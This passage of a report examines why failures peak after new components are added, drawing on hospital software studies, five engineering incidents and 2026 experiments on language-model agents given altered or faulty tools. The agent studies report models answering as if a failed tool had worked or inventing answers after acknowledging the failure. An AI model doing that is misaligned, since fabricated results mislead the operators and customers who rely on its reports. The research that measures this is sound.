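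Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, summarise how the system may have done harm. Doctors spent more time entering orders and less on care. The hospital had also moved drugs from the bedside to its pharmacy, which delayed treatment. That move was a decision about where to keep drugs, separate from the software. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) drew attention to this distinction in the title of their letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*.

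A second children's hospital then installed the same system, after its leaders had conferred with those of the original hospital. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no increase in deaths in the second hospital's intensive care unit, so the software alone was evidently not enough to raise mortality.

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied the question on a larger scale with records from Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared 17 hospitals that switched to a new electronic record system with 399 others in the same regions, over the 90 days before and after each switch. Deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15% in the 17 hospitals, before any adjustment. After subtracting the change at the comparison hospitals to remove seasonal and regional trends, the researchers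 found no significant effect on deaths, readmissions or adverse safety events.

The studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Han and colleagues studied one hospital without a comparison group, so they could not rule out the effect of another change in the same five months. Their patients were also unusually vulnerable to delay, since many needed rapid treatment. Most older Medicare patients can wait a few extra minutes for a drug, so a delay that would kill a critically ill child may not measurably harm them.

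Averaging can also hide a bad installation. Suppose mortality didn't change at 16 of the 17 hospitals that Barnett and colleagues studied, and doubled at the other. If the hospitals were all the same size, the average death rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, about as much as the unadjusted increase that the researchers observed and could not distinguish from chance. So their result is good evidence that the typical switch does not cause many deaths, but it can't exclude an occasional disaster like the one Han and colleagues reported.

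Later reviews suggest that large increases in mortality are uncommon. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a 2024 review, pooled 42 studies, of which only two, including Han and colleagues', found a statistically significant increase. However, most of these studies were not designed to isolate the first weeks after installation, and comparing whole years could hide a brief rise.

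Errors may peak early even when deaths don't. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a 2023 review, describes a large health system where reports of medication safety problems in children rose fivefold after a switch and returned to their earlier level within three months. Some of that rise may reflect staff reporting more problems while the system was new. At another site, Weill Cornell, prescribing errors were highest before the switch and fell over the following two years. Only one type, inappropriate abbreviations, rose at first and then declined, and the researchers attributed the decline partly to continued refinement of the system. A single addition can therefore reduce most errors from the start while temporarily increasing one kind.

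A study of 3,249 US hospitals gives mixed evidence that deaths peak soon after hospitals adopt electronic records. *Switch to electronic health records tied to fewer hospital deaths* (Dworetzky, 2018) reports that each electronic function in place at the start of the study was associated with 0.11 more deaths per 100 admissions. The death rate then fell by 0.09 percentage points a year for each of those functions, which looks like an early harm that shrinks with experience. But each function added during the study was associated with a drop of 0.21 percentage points, whereas an early peak would have produced a rise. The higher death rate at the start may also reflect sicker patients at hospitals that adopt software sooner.

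Record systems can also cause a lasting rise in failures, because a hospital that depends on one is disrupted whenever it goes down. Healthcare Dive cites a government survey in which 59% of US hospitals had an unplanned outage of their record system in 2014, and about a quarter of those delayed patient care as a result.

### How large the early peak is

The records measure different things over different periods, but the approximate sizes are still useful:

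| Addition or transition | Measure | Early level compared with normal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant outside normal operation | Incidents per hour | At least 9 times | As long as the plant is in that state |
| First flight of a new rocket | Failed flights | About 15 times | Improves after the first two flights |
| First two flights of a new or modified rocket, experienced US developer | Failed flights | About 3 times | Roughly ten flights |
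| Ordering system, one children's hospital | Deaths among transferred children | 2.3 times | Unknown; the study ended after five months |
| New record system, one health system | Reported medication problems in children | 5 times | Up to three months |
| New record systems, 17 hospitals | Deaths among Medicare patients | No significant rise | 90 days studied |

The table probably exaggerates how common large peaks are, because investigators look into explosions and unexpected deaths, while few people write up an installation in which nothing happened. Only the last row comes from a study that chose its cases without knowing their outcomes and also followed a comparison group. It shows no significant rise. Early peaks seem to be common in entirely new systems and only occasional when a working organisation adds one component.

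A shop's refund tool is comparable to a single component, so the 45% failure rate of new rockets is a poor guide to it. If refund errors followed the fivefold rise in medication reports, an error rate that eventually settled at 1% would start at 5% and take up to three months to fall. If they followed the pattern at the typical hospital in Barnett and colleagues' study, the shop would notice no difference in serious outcomes.

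The speed of the switch does not seem to determine whether harm follows. Han and colleagues' hospital took six days to introduce its system, whereas the 17 hospitals in Barnett and colleagues' study each switched in a single day. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the study excluded hospitals that had staggered the change, so gradual introduction can't be the reason it found no harm. The harmful installation, at Han and colleagues' hospital, coincided with a new way of storing and delivering urgent drugs. For an agent, the equivalent would be a shop that connects the refund tool and, in the same week, removes the staff member who used to approve each payment.

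## Engineering case reports: five failures of newly added functions and data feeds

Statistics on rockets and hospital software show the size of an early peak, but not how one addition leads to a failure. Accident investigators, and some companies reporting on their own outages, have traced the steps in detail. Five of the best-documented cases involve a rocket, a stock-trading system, an airliner, security software and an internet network.

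These cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often additions fail. Nobody has counted the similar changes that went smoothly, but there must be very many. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company in the last case started the release process for one of its systems more than 50 times in a week. Hindsight also makes each fault look easier to catch than it was. The cases are still useful because the causes of the faults are known, so we can check whether shadow mode or a staged rollout would have worked.

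### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a guidance unit that engineers had carried over, almost unchanged, from Ariane 4. The unit had a good record, but it had never flown Ariane 5's flight path.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. One routine in the guidance unit converted a number related to that speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number never got that large on Ariane 4, but it passed the limit about 30 seconds after Ariane 5 lifted off. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer received diagnostic data from the failed unit,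 treated it as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket broke up about two seconds later.

The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5. It aligned the guidance unit before launch, and Ariane 4 kept it running into the flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart quickly. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. The Board presumed that engineers kept the routine on Ariane 5 because they did not want to change software that worked.

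The engineers had also considered the type of error that occurred. Seven variables could have caused it, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing capacity, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data.

The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of its specification. The project had planned to use the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it dropped them in favor of software models. It did so partly because it considered the units fully tested already and partly because the simulator could not feed them precise enough signals. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but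 thought the project had taken a clear risk.

After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure. This was close to a shadow trial, with real software, realistic inputs and no rocket under its control. The Board believed that a similar ground test would have exposed the fault before launch. Shadowing the unit on more Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed it, because those flights never produced values above the limit.

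A staged rollout is less useful here because a rocket can't fly just a small fraction of a flight. The maiden flight was in effect the first stage, and the fault it revealed destroyed the rocket.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician missed one server during an installation. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

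The new code let Knight's customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which opened that morning. It ran in Knight's order router, which splits each customer order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 without deleting it. Seven of the router's eight servers received the new code, but on the eighth, setting the flag to "yes" still activated Power Peg.

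Power Peg no longer worked properly either. It was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked this and didn't retest the function. So the eighth server kept sending orders for customer requests that had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 trades per order.

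The failed assumption was that the flag meant the same thing on every server. The two versions of GitHub's MCP server create a similar hazard because they treat the same call differently.

Knight had installed the code in stages, on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August, so all the servers presumably received their first orders that used the flag on the same morning.

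A staged opening would have helped more. If Knight had let only two of the 212 orders through at first, and each order had done equal damage, it would have lost about $4 million. That is still a large loss on two small orders, and a limit on the router's output would have been better protection. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

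Shadow mode could have caught the fault if Knight had run it on the eight real servers and included simulated trades. One server would then have behaved differently from the other seven, because Power Peg would have kept sending orders after it should have stopped. A trial on a test machine with the new code correctly installed would have shown nothing wrong.

Someone would also have had to look at the results. From about 8:01 that morning, pre-market orders triggered 97 automatic emails to Knight staff containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

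Knight's attempt to undo the change made matters worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. An operator who relies on rolling back needs to know how the old version will handle the new inputs.

There had been a warning in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise and mistakenly kept using it to generate price quotes on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

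### Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a new flight-control function. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS was meant to compensate for this, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When a sensor reported too high an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

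MCAS acted on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few. The plane hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the two sensors' readings differed by 59 degrees. The recorded data suggest that the crew switched off the electric controls MCAS used, but the controls were back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down again.

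Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activations in a simulator, including one at full strength. It moved the stabilizer directly without simulating a cause, so the test pilots had only that problem to solve. A real sensor fault also made the pilots' control columns shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing's safety assessment, following guidance from the US aviation regulator, assumed that pilots would readily recognise and correct the movement, so it classified an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes two more gaps that Indonesia's investigators identified. Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew did not, and Boeing had not considered repeated activations. When Boeing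 extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the classification unchanged.

The Lion Air accident involved a newly fitted part as well as a new function. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian investigation, found that the faulty sensor was installed before the plane's previous flight. MCAS caused trouble on that flight too, but a different crew switched off the electric controls and flew on manually. The captain reported several alerts after landing, but the written record was incomplete and the fault remained. The sensor's first flight had therefore given the kind of warning that commissioning is meant to produce.

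Engineers could have run MCAS in shadow mode, recording its commands without letting it move the stabilizer. The records would have looked normal until a sensor failed, when they would have shown MCAS commanding nose-down movements during an ordinary climb. If one flight in 100,000 had such a fault, a trial of 1,000 flights would have had a 1% chance of including one. A staged rollout would have had the same problem, and its flights would have carried passengers.

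A shadow trial also could not have revealed how pilots respond, because in shadow mode the plane does nothing they need to respond to. The better test was to feed a false sensor reading into a simulator and let the pilots deal with everything that followed. Operators who rely on a person to stop an agent's mistakes face a similar question, because a reviewer who spots a single wrong refund in a calm test may miss it among several confusing error messages.

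### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The crashes grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and broadcasters.

CrowdStrike's program runs on each customer's computer and reads small files of detection rules, which the company sends out frequently. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a version of the program released in February 2024 introduced a new type of rule for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20.

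The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because no rule made the program read the 21st field. CrowdStrike ran automated tests and a stress test, then released four rules of the new type in March and April, all of which accepted any value in that field. One of two rules released on 19 July looked for a specific value there, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

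CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the new rules, but it compared them only with the definition, which was wrong. Nobody had tried the rules in the program before their release. An operator makes the same mistake by checking an agent's calls against a tool's description without running the tool.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the earlier successful releases among the company's reasons for confidence in the new ones. Those releases gave no evidence about the fault, because none of these four rules could have exposed it. A clean record is some evidence of safety when each task has some chance of exposing a fault, as it did for the integrations that survived 100 tasks.

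The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and reached an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute. CrowdStrike then withdrew it, but customers took ten days to bring about 99% of installations of the affected type back online.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught this fault, because computers crashed soon after they received the file and CrowdStrike would have noticed if even a hundred of its own machines had gone down. The company already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay a version or two behind. Neither safeguard applied to rule files, which the company treated as data and sent to everyone at once. It has since started releasing them in stages too.

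Running the update in shadow mode on customers' computers would not have been safe, because the damage came from reading the file, before the program could do anything with the result. CrowdStrike sent the update to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so it was already close to a shadow trial. A useful shadow trial would have needed separate machines, or at least a separate process whose failure could not crash Windows.

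### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. For about three hours on 18 November 2025, many visitors to those sites got an error page. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC that did not directly involve web traffic.

The database supplied a bot-detection system, in which a machine-learning model scores how likely each web request is to be automated. The model uses about 60 traits, or "features", listed in a file. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. The query selected the columns of a certain table without specifying a database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterwards it also returned those of the underlying copy in a second, and the duplicates took the file past 200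 features. The program that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200, so it crashed.

The limit was more than three times the normal size, which probably looked generous. The engineers had assumed that a file from Cloudflare's own systems would always be valid, and the file went out without being tested. Cloudflare has since decided to check such files as strictly as user input.

The database change was rolled out in stages. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each run of the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran. Each file went to the whole network within seconds, so staging the database change did not protect the network. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, went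 down by coincidence.

The same file also caused two different kinds of failure. Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its traffic software, and the new version returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have turned away many real visitors with no error. Engineers would have missed the second failure in a staged rollout of the file if they had monitored only error pages.

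Shadow mode could have caught both problems. Cloudflare could have loaded each new file into an idle copy of the bot system and compared its scores with those from the previous file. The new version would have crashed without affecting anyone, and the old version's zero scores would have been obvious.

Cloudflare now releases configuration gradually in most cases, and its software goes back to the last working file if it can't read a new one. The company expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it. This estimate is plausible, but it comes from the people who designed the fixes. On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had finished the fixes, another configuration change reached every server within seconds and caused a 25-minute outage for 28% of the applications Cloudflare serves.

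*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a third outage, caused by a new automatic task that was meant to improve safety by replacing a risky manual procedure. The task should have removed only those blocks of customer-owned internet addresses that were awaiting deletion, but because of a malformed request, it received a list of all the blocks and began deleting them. It worked gradually, and had withdrawn about a quarter of the blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The slow pace would not have limited the harm if nobody had noticed the problem. Engineers had successfully tested the steps that a customer would take, but not what the task would do on its own. An operator who tests a tool by hand before giving it to an agent can leave the same gap.

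### Comparing the five cases

In every case except the 737 MAX, the change exposed a fault in code that was already there. Ariane's alignment routine and Knight's Power Peg were years old, and CrowdStrike's program had been on customers' computers since February. Tests of the new part alone would have passed. The shop therefore needs to retest its agent's old tools when new data arrives. A refund tool may work correctly for a year of orders in dollars, with the agent multiplying each amount by 100 to convert it to cents. When the shop starts selling in yen, which has no smaller unit, an agent that still multiplies by 100 will make partial refunds a hundred times too large.

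The cases also make it less clear that failures peak early. Ariane 5 failed within a minute of its first launch, and Cloudflare's network within half an hour of the database change. CrowdStrike's failure came minutes after a new rule but 142 days after the new rule type. It looks late when measured from the day the function went into service, but immediate when measured from the function's first new kind of input. An operator who watches a new tool closely for its first month may therefore have stopped by the time the first unusual request arrives.

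| Case | What was new | What testing left out | Failed assumption about inputs | How fast harm spread | Would shadow mode have caught it? | Would a staged rollout have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Flight path for a reused guidance unit | The new flight path | A speed-related value would stay within its limit | Break-up about 2 seconds after guidance failed | Yes, in a ground test with the new flight path | Only by losing the first rocket |
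| Knight Capital | Trading code that reused an old flag | The old function still on one server | The flag meant the same on every server | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Only on the real servers, with simulated trades | Not as Knight did it; admitting a few orders first would have cut the loss |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Automatic nose-down function | A faulty sensor and the alarms it causes | Pilots would quickly correct the effects of a false reading | Minutes on each flight; second crash four months after the first | Only if a sensor failed during the trial | Only if a sensor failed, with passengers at risk |
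| CrowdStrike | Detection rule that used a 21st field | A specific value in that field | The program would supply all 21 fields | 8.5 million devices in 78 minutes | Only on separate machines or in an isolated process | Almost certainly |
| Cloudflare | Database permissions that enlarged a data file | The enlarged file | The file would never exceed 200 features | First errors 15 to 23 minutes after the change | Yes, on an idle copy | Yes for the crashes, if applied to the file; the zero scores needed separate monitoring |

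## Experiments on agents: using unfamiliar or altered tools

Accident reports cover only the changes that went wrong, but in an experiment, researchers can alter a tool, keep everything else the same and count how often agents fail. Several teams did this with language-model agents in 2026 and found that altered tools cause failures, partly because of habits the models formed with the original tools. Agents also often accept a wrong result if it arrives without an error message.

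### Habits from earlier training

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use a fixed set of tools and then changed the tools. Their simulated environment had 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One returned a place's name when given its phone number, and another returned its coordinates when given its name, so getting from a phone number to coordinates required both. The researchers replaced real names and numbers with random ones so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They used 6,050 questions for training and 880 for testing.

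The study compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts the questions itself and earns a reward, here mostly for correct answers. Both methods brought the model close to perfect accuracy with the original tools.

The hardest tests then changed those tools in four ways:

- A tool kept its familiar name, but its new description forbade the agent to use it.
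- A tool returned a message that it was obsolete and that the agent should use a different one.
- The documentation reversed the order of two tools, so the agent needed the result of tool B before it could call tool A.
- A tool that the agent needed failed, and no other tool could do its job. The right response was to say that the task was impossible.

The table gives the results for supervised fine-tuning. The first three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost compared with unaltered tools.

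| Model | Misleading name | Redirection to another tool | Reversed order | Refused after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2% |
| After 800 steps of fine-tuning | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| After 800 steps that included altered examples | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the model less adaptable. The effect looks larger than it is in the first row, because the model got fewer questions right before fine-tuning and so had fewer points to lose. This problem doesn't affect the fall in refusals from 12.2% to 0.2%. The losses were even larger after only 200 steps, so most of the damage came early.

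The twelve tools were just as new to the model before fine-tuning, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why it did so much worse afterward. Fine-tuning had taught it habits that no longer fit. When the researchers changed a discount tool's multiplier from 0.5 to 0.1 and said so in its description, the fine-tuned model still tended to calculate with 0.5.

An operator who fine-tunes a model on its own tools therefore takes a risk each time one of them changes. A shop that uses a general-purpose model could face a milder version of this problem if its refund tool resembles a well-known one. For example, if the tool looks like Stripe's but takes dollars instead of cents, a model that has learned Stripe's format might enter 1200 to refund the $12 mug. Unless the tool caps refunds at the price paid, the customer would then get $1,200.

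The model trained by reinforcement learning was more adaptable than the fine-tuned model. It was less often misled by familiar names, and it switched tools when a message told it to, whereas the fine-tuned model often treated that message as a successful result and carried on. When the researchers added a tool that did several old steps at once, the model trained by reinforcement learning used it. Both models coped with simple format changes but did badly when the researchers reversed the order of two tools.

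Neither model refused often enough after a fatal error. The fine-tuned model answered as if the tool had worked, while the other typically acknowledged the failure, with words such as "It seems the tool is not available", and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that the reward caused this, because every training question had an answer and training never rewarded refusing.

The last row of the table shows how much the training examples matter. For this version, the researchers altered 30% of the examples. Some contained an unexpected message followed by a correct recovery, some contained a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some had reworded tool names and descriptions. Each kind mostly helped with its own problem. Training on the fatal-error examples alone raised the refusal rate to 99.2% but left a 36.5-point loss on redirection.

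These gains are large, and the small losses in the other columns show that the model wasn't just refusing everything. But the fatal errors it was trained on closely resembled those in the test, so it learned to handle kinds of trouble that its developers had anticipated. Nobody had anticipated the kinds that caused the accidents at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reports that a remedy other than retraining, repairing an agent's calls as it makes them, can correct failures caused by renamed fields and outdated descriptions.

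### Larger models and changing toolsets

Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models companies now deploy. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026. Each of its 201 tasks took about four tool calls, and the models had an average of 26 tools to choose from. To simulate updates by the tools' developers, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then added, merged and removed tools, changed their parameters and rewrote their descriptions over five rounds, while preserving what the original tools could do. An automated judge scored each attempt from 1 to 10.

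| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes | Loss | Loss with older real versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The three models performed almost equally well with the original tools, but when the tools changed, Opus's performance dropped less than half as much as that of the other two. An operator therefore can't tell from an agent's current performance how well it will handle a change in its tools. The weakest models' performance barely changed, but only because they failed most of the tasks from the start.

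Adding a tool was the most harmful kind of change, lowering scores by 0.96 points on average, while removing one reduced them by 0.13. The developer model also adjusted existing tools to fit the new ones, so these tests didn't isolate the effect of adding a tool. Rewriting a tool's description lowered scores by 0.81 points even though the tool still did the same job. In one case, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it searched by city name and found them all. The new description included a note that a different tool could supply station codes, so the agent looked up codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains.

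That agent chose suitable tools and called them correctly. Across the three models in the table, Liu and colleagues found no significant increase in malformed calls or poor choices of tool, but errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%. Software that only checks whether calls are valid would miss most of the added errors.

Whether newness caused the losses is less clear. In a smaller test with real servers (the last column of the table), the altered tools were *older* versions of the current ones, and scores fell almost as much as with the simulated updates. A likely reason is that the researchers wrote the tasks for the current tools and used trial runs to screen out unsuitable tasks. Switching to either newer or older versions would then tend to lower the scores.

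This weakens the study as evidence about new tools, but deployed agents go through a similar selection. The shop kept its agent because it worked with the tools it had, and staff probably adjusted its instructions until it did. Changing those tools is more likely to make the agent perform worse than better.

Such changes are common. Liu and colleagues traced the histories of 515 MCP servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had disappeared. In their weekly checks of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over three months.

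### Whether practice helps

If agents fail because a tool is unfamiliar, practice with it should reduce the failures. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. Their method, ToolMaster, trains a model to try the available tools on sample inputs before it starts on the user's question. During training, the model first imitates a stronger model's trials and then improves through reinforcement learning.

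On a standard set of tool-use questions, Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.4% without extra training and 66.4% after training on examples that included experimenting and correcting mistakes. With training examples that went straight to the solution, it solved 61.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary training, and about 5 points came from learning to experiment and correct mistakes.

Trials helped more on questions that needed an unfamiliar tool. Gao and colleagues counted a tool as unfamiliar if its documentation was unlike that of any tool in the training data. Trials also corrected the model's bias toward familiar tools, which it otherwise called too often, even on questions that needed familiar and unfamiliar tools equally.

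This is the best evidence here that practice reduces failures, but the model repeats its trials for every question and retains nothing from the previous question.

Gao and colleagues warn that trials may be unsafe with tools that have side effects, such as changing data. A trial refund pays a real customer unless the shop provides a test copy of the tool that moves no money. Looking up a few old orders in a new delivery feed is much safer.

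An agent could keep what it learns in a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a memory component and tested it on the tools that had been through five rounds of changes. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. However, they reported results with memory only for the changed tools. The memory might have helped just as much with the original ones, in which case it did not specifically help the agent adapt to the changes.

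An agent's memory can also make a tool change more harmful. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, give the example of two people whose agents use the same statistics tool. When the tool's format changes, an agent with no history may recover after one failed call, while an agent with stored notes and a saved reporting routine may keep sending requests in the old format and carry the error into other work. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) offers a benchmark for catching this problem early. The benchmark is built from 49 stored procedures for programming agents and tests whether software can distinguish outside changes that will break them from harmless ones.

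Qian and colleagues also propose a direct measure of how long the disruption lasts, which they call adaptation latency. Let $z_r$ be 1 if the agent succeeds on the $r$-th relevant task after a change and 0 if it fails. For a chosen run length $m$, the latency is

$$\alpha_L=\min\{\,r : z_r=z_{r+1}=\dots=z_{r+m-1}=1\,\}$$

If the agent fails, succeeds, fails and then succeeds three times in a row, the latency for $m=3$ is 4, because the run of successes starts at the fourth task.

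The measure needs a comparison with an unchanged tool. An agent that never learns and has a constant 80% success rate would still have an average latency of about 2.8, because early failures happen by chance. With that comparison, the measure could show whether the failure rate really falls with use. Qian and colleagues present the measure as a proposal. None of the 15 benchmarks they examined both follows agents with different stored histories through the same change and measures the effects on their other abilities. How quickly a deployed agent recovers from a change, if at all, is still largely unmeasured.

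### Wrong results without an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared how agents handle silent failures and explicit errors.

The study used 24 simulated tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, and six models from three families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In each of 1,920 trials, software between the agent and its tools either did nothing or introduced one fault. The tool could time out, become unavailable, reject a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or return a plausible wrong value. To create a wrong value, the software might change a number by 20 to 60%, replace a field or drop an item from a list. Another model, which wasn't told about the faults, read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

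| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Became unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected a parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to more than 90% of explicit errors, regardless of type, but to only 58.8% of wrong values. The 58.8% figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also raised a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. If they would have raised a problem at that same rate in the wrong-value trials even without a wrong value, then the wrong value prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the trials where they would otherwise have raised none.

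The last column shows a clear loss only from tools that became unavailable, not from wrong values. However, it measures only the final state of files, bookings and other records. An agent that reads a false delivery report and tells a customer that the parcel has arrived leaves every record correct. The test could also have missed small effects, because even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

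Neither longer reasoning nor an instruction to check results helped. Each model family included a version that reasons at length before acting. After a fault, these versions changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than their counterparts, but they noticed problems 9.3 points less often and recovered no more often. There were only three pairs, and technical trouble with one of the DeepSeek models makes that comparison less reliable. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly, after each call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed about as many wrong values with this instruction (59.6%) as without it (60.6%). A short warning did help in an earlier experiment that Kraishan cites, but those models were judging a single output rather than working through a task.

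*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with different faults. Five agent setups passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but 48% of those in which it returned bad data. The setups varied a lot on bad data. One using a DeepSeek model passed 29 of 40 tests, and one using GPT-4.1 mini passed 15.

In both studies, the agent could sometimes have discovered the fault later in the task. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true value in time, reveal it after the agent has acted, or never reveal it. Two agents can therefore get the same score even though only one had a chance to notice the fault. Kraishan's faults occurred once, and the tools worked normally afterward, so checking again could expose them. But a new delivery feed that always marks parcels as delivered while they are still at the depot will give the same false answer however often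 the agent checks. The only contrary evidence may come from the customer, so a shop that wants its agent to catch such errors has to let it take the customer's word seriously.

A tool's results can also change without notice. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. In every replay from day 22 onward, the same seven tools returned results that differed from the originals, although each server still reported its original version number. At least one tool in the set reports current conditions, so its answers should change. Still, an operator who retests tools only when the version number changes would not have retested any of the seven.

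### What a check after a change has to include

Operators can test an agent's work before they put a changed tool back into use. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how many silent failures such tests miss. They studied 60 documented changes in widely used software, including two programming environments and a database. In one change, Python's function for adding numbers became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those stored in a company's ledger. After each change, a language model had to repair a small program so that it still served its original purpose.

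In the main experiment, models built their repairs from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and count how many wrong ones a test would accept. A test with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the release note, cut this to 6.5% without causing the test to reject any more correct repairs.

The shop that starts selling in yen could use the same approach and test its refund agent on an order in yen. That test would show that the agent still multiplies by 100, which more tests in dollars would miss.

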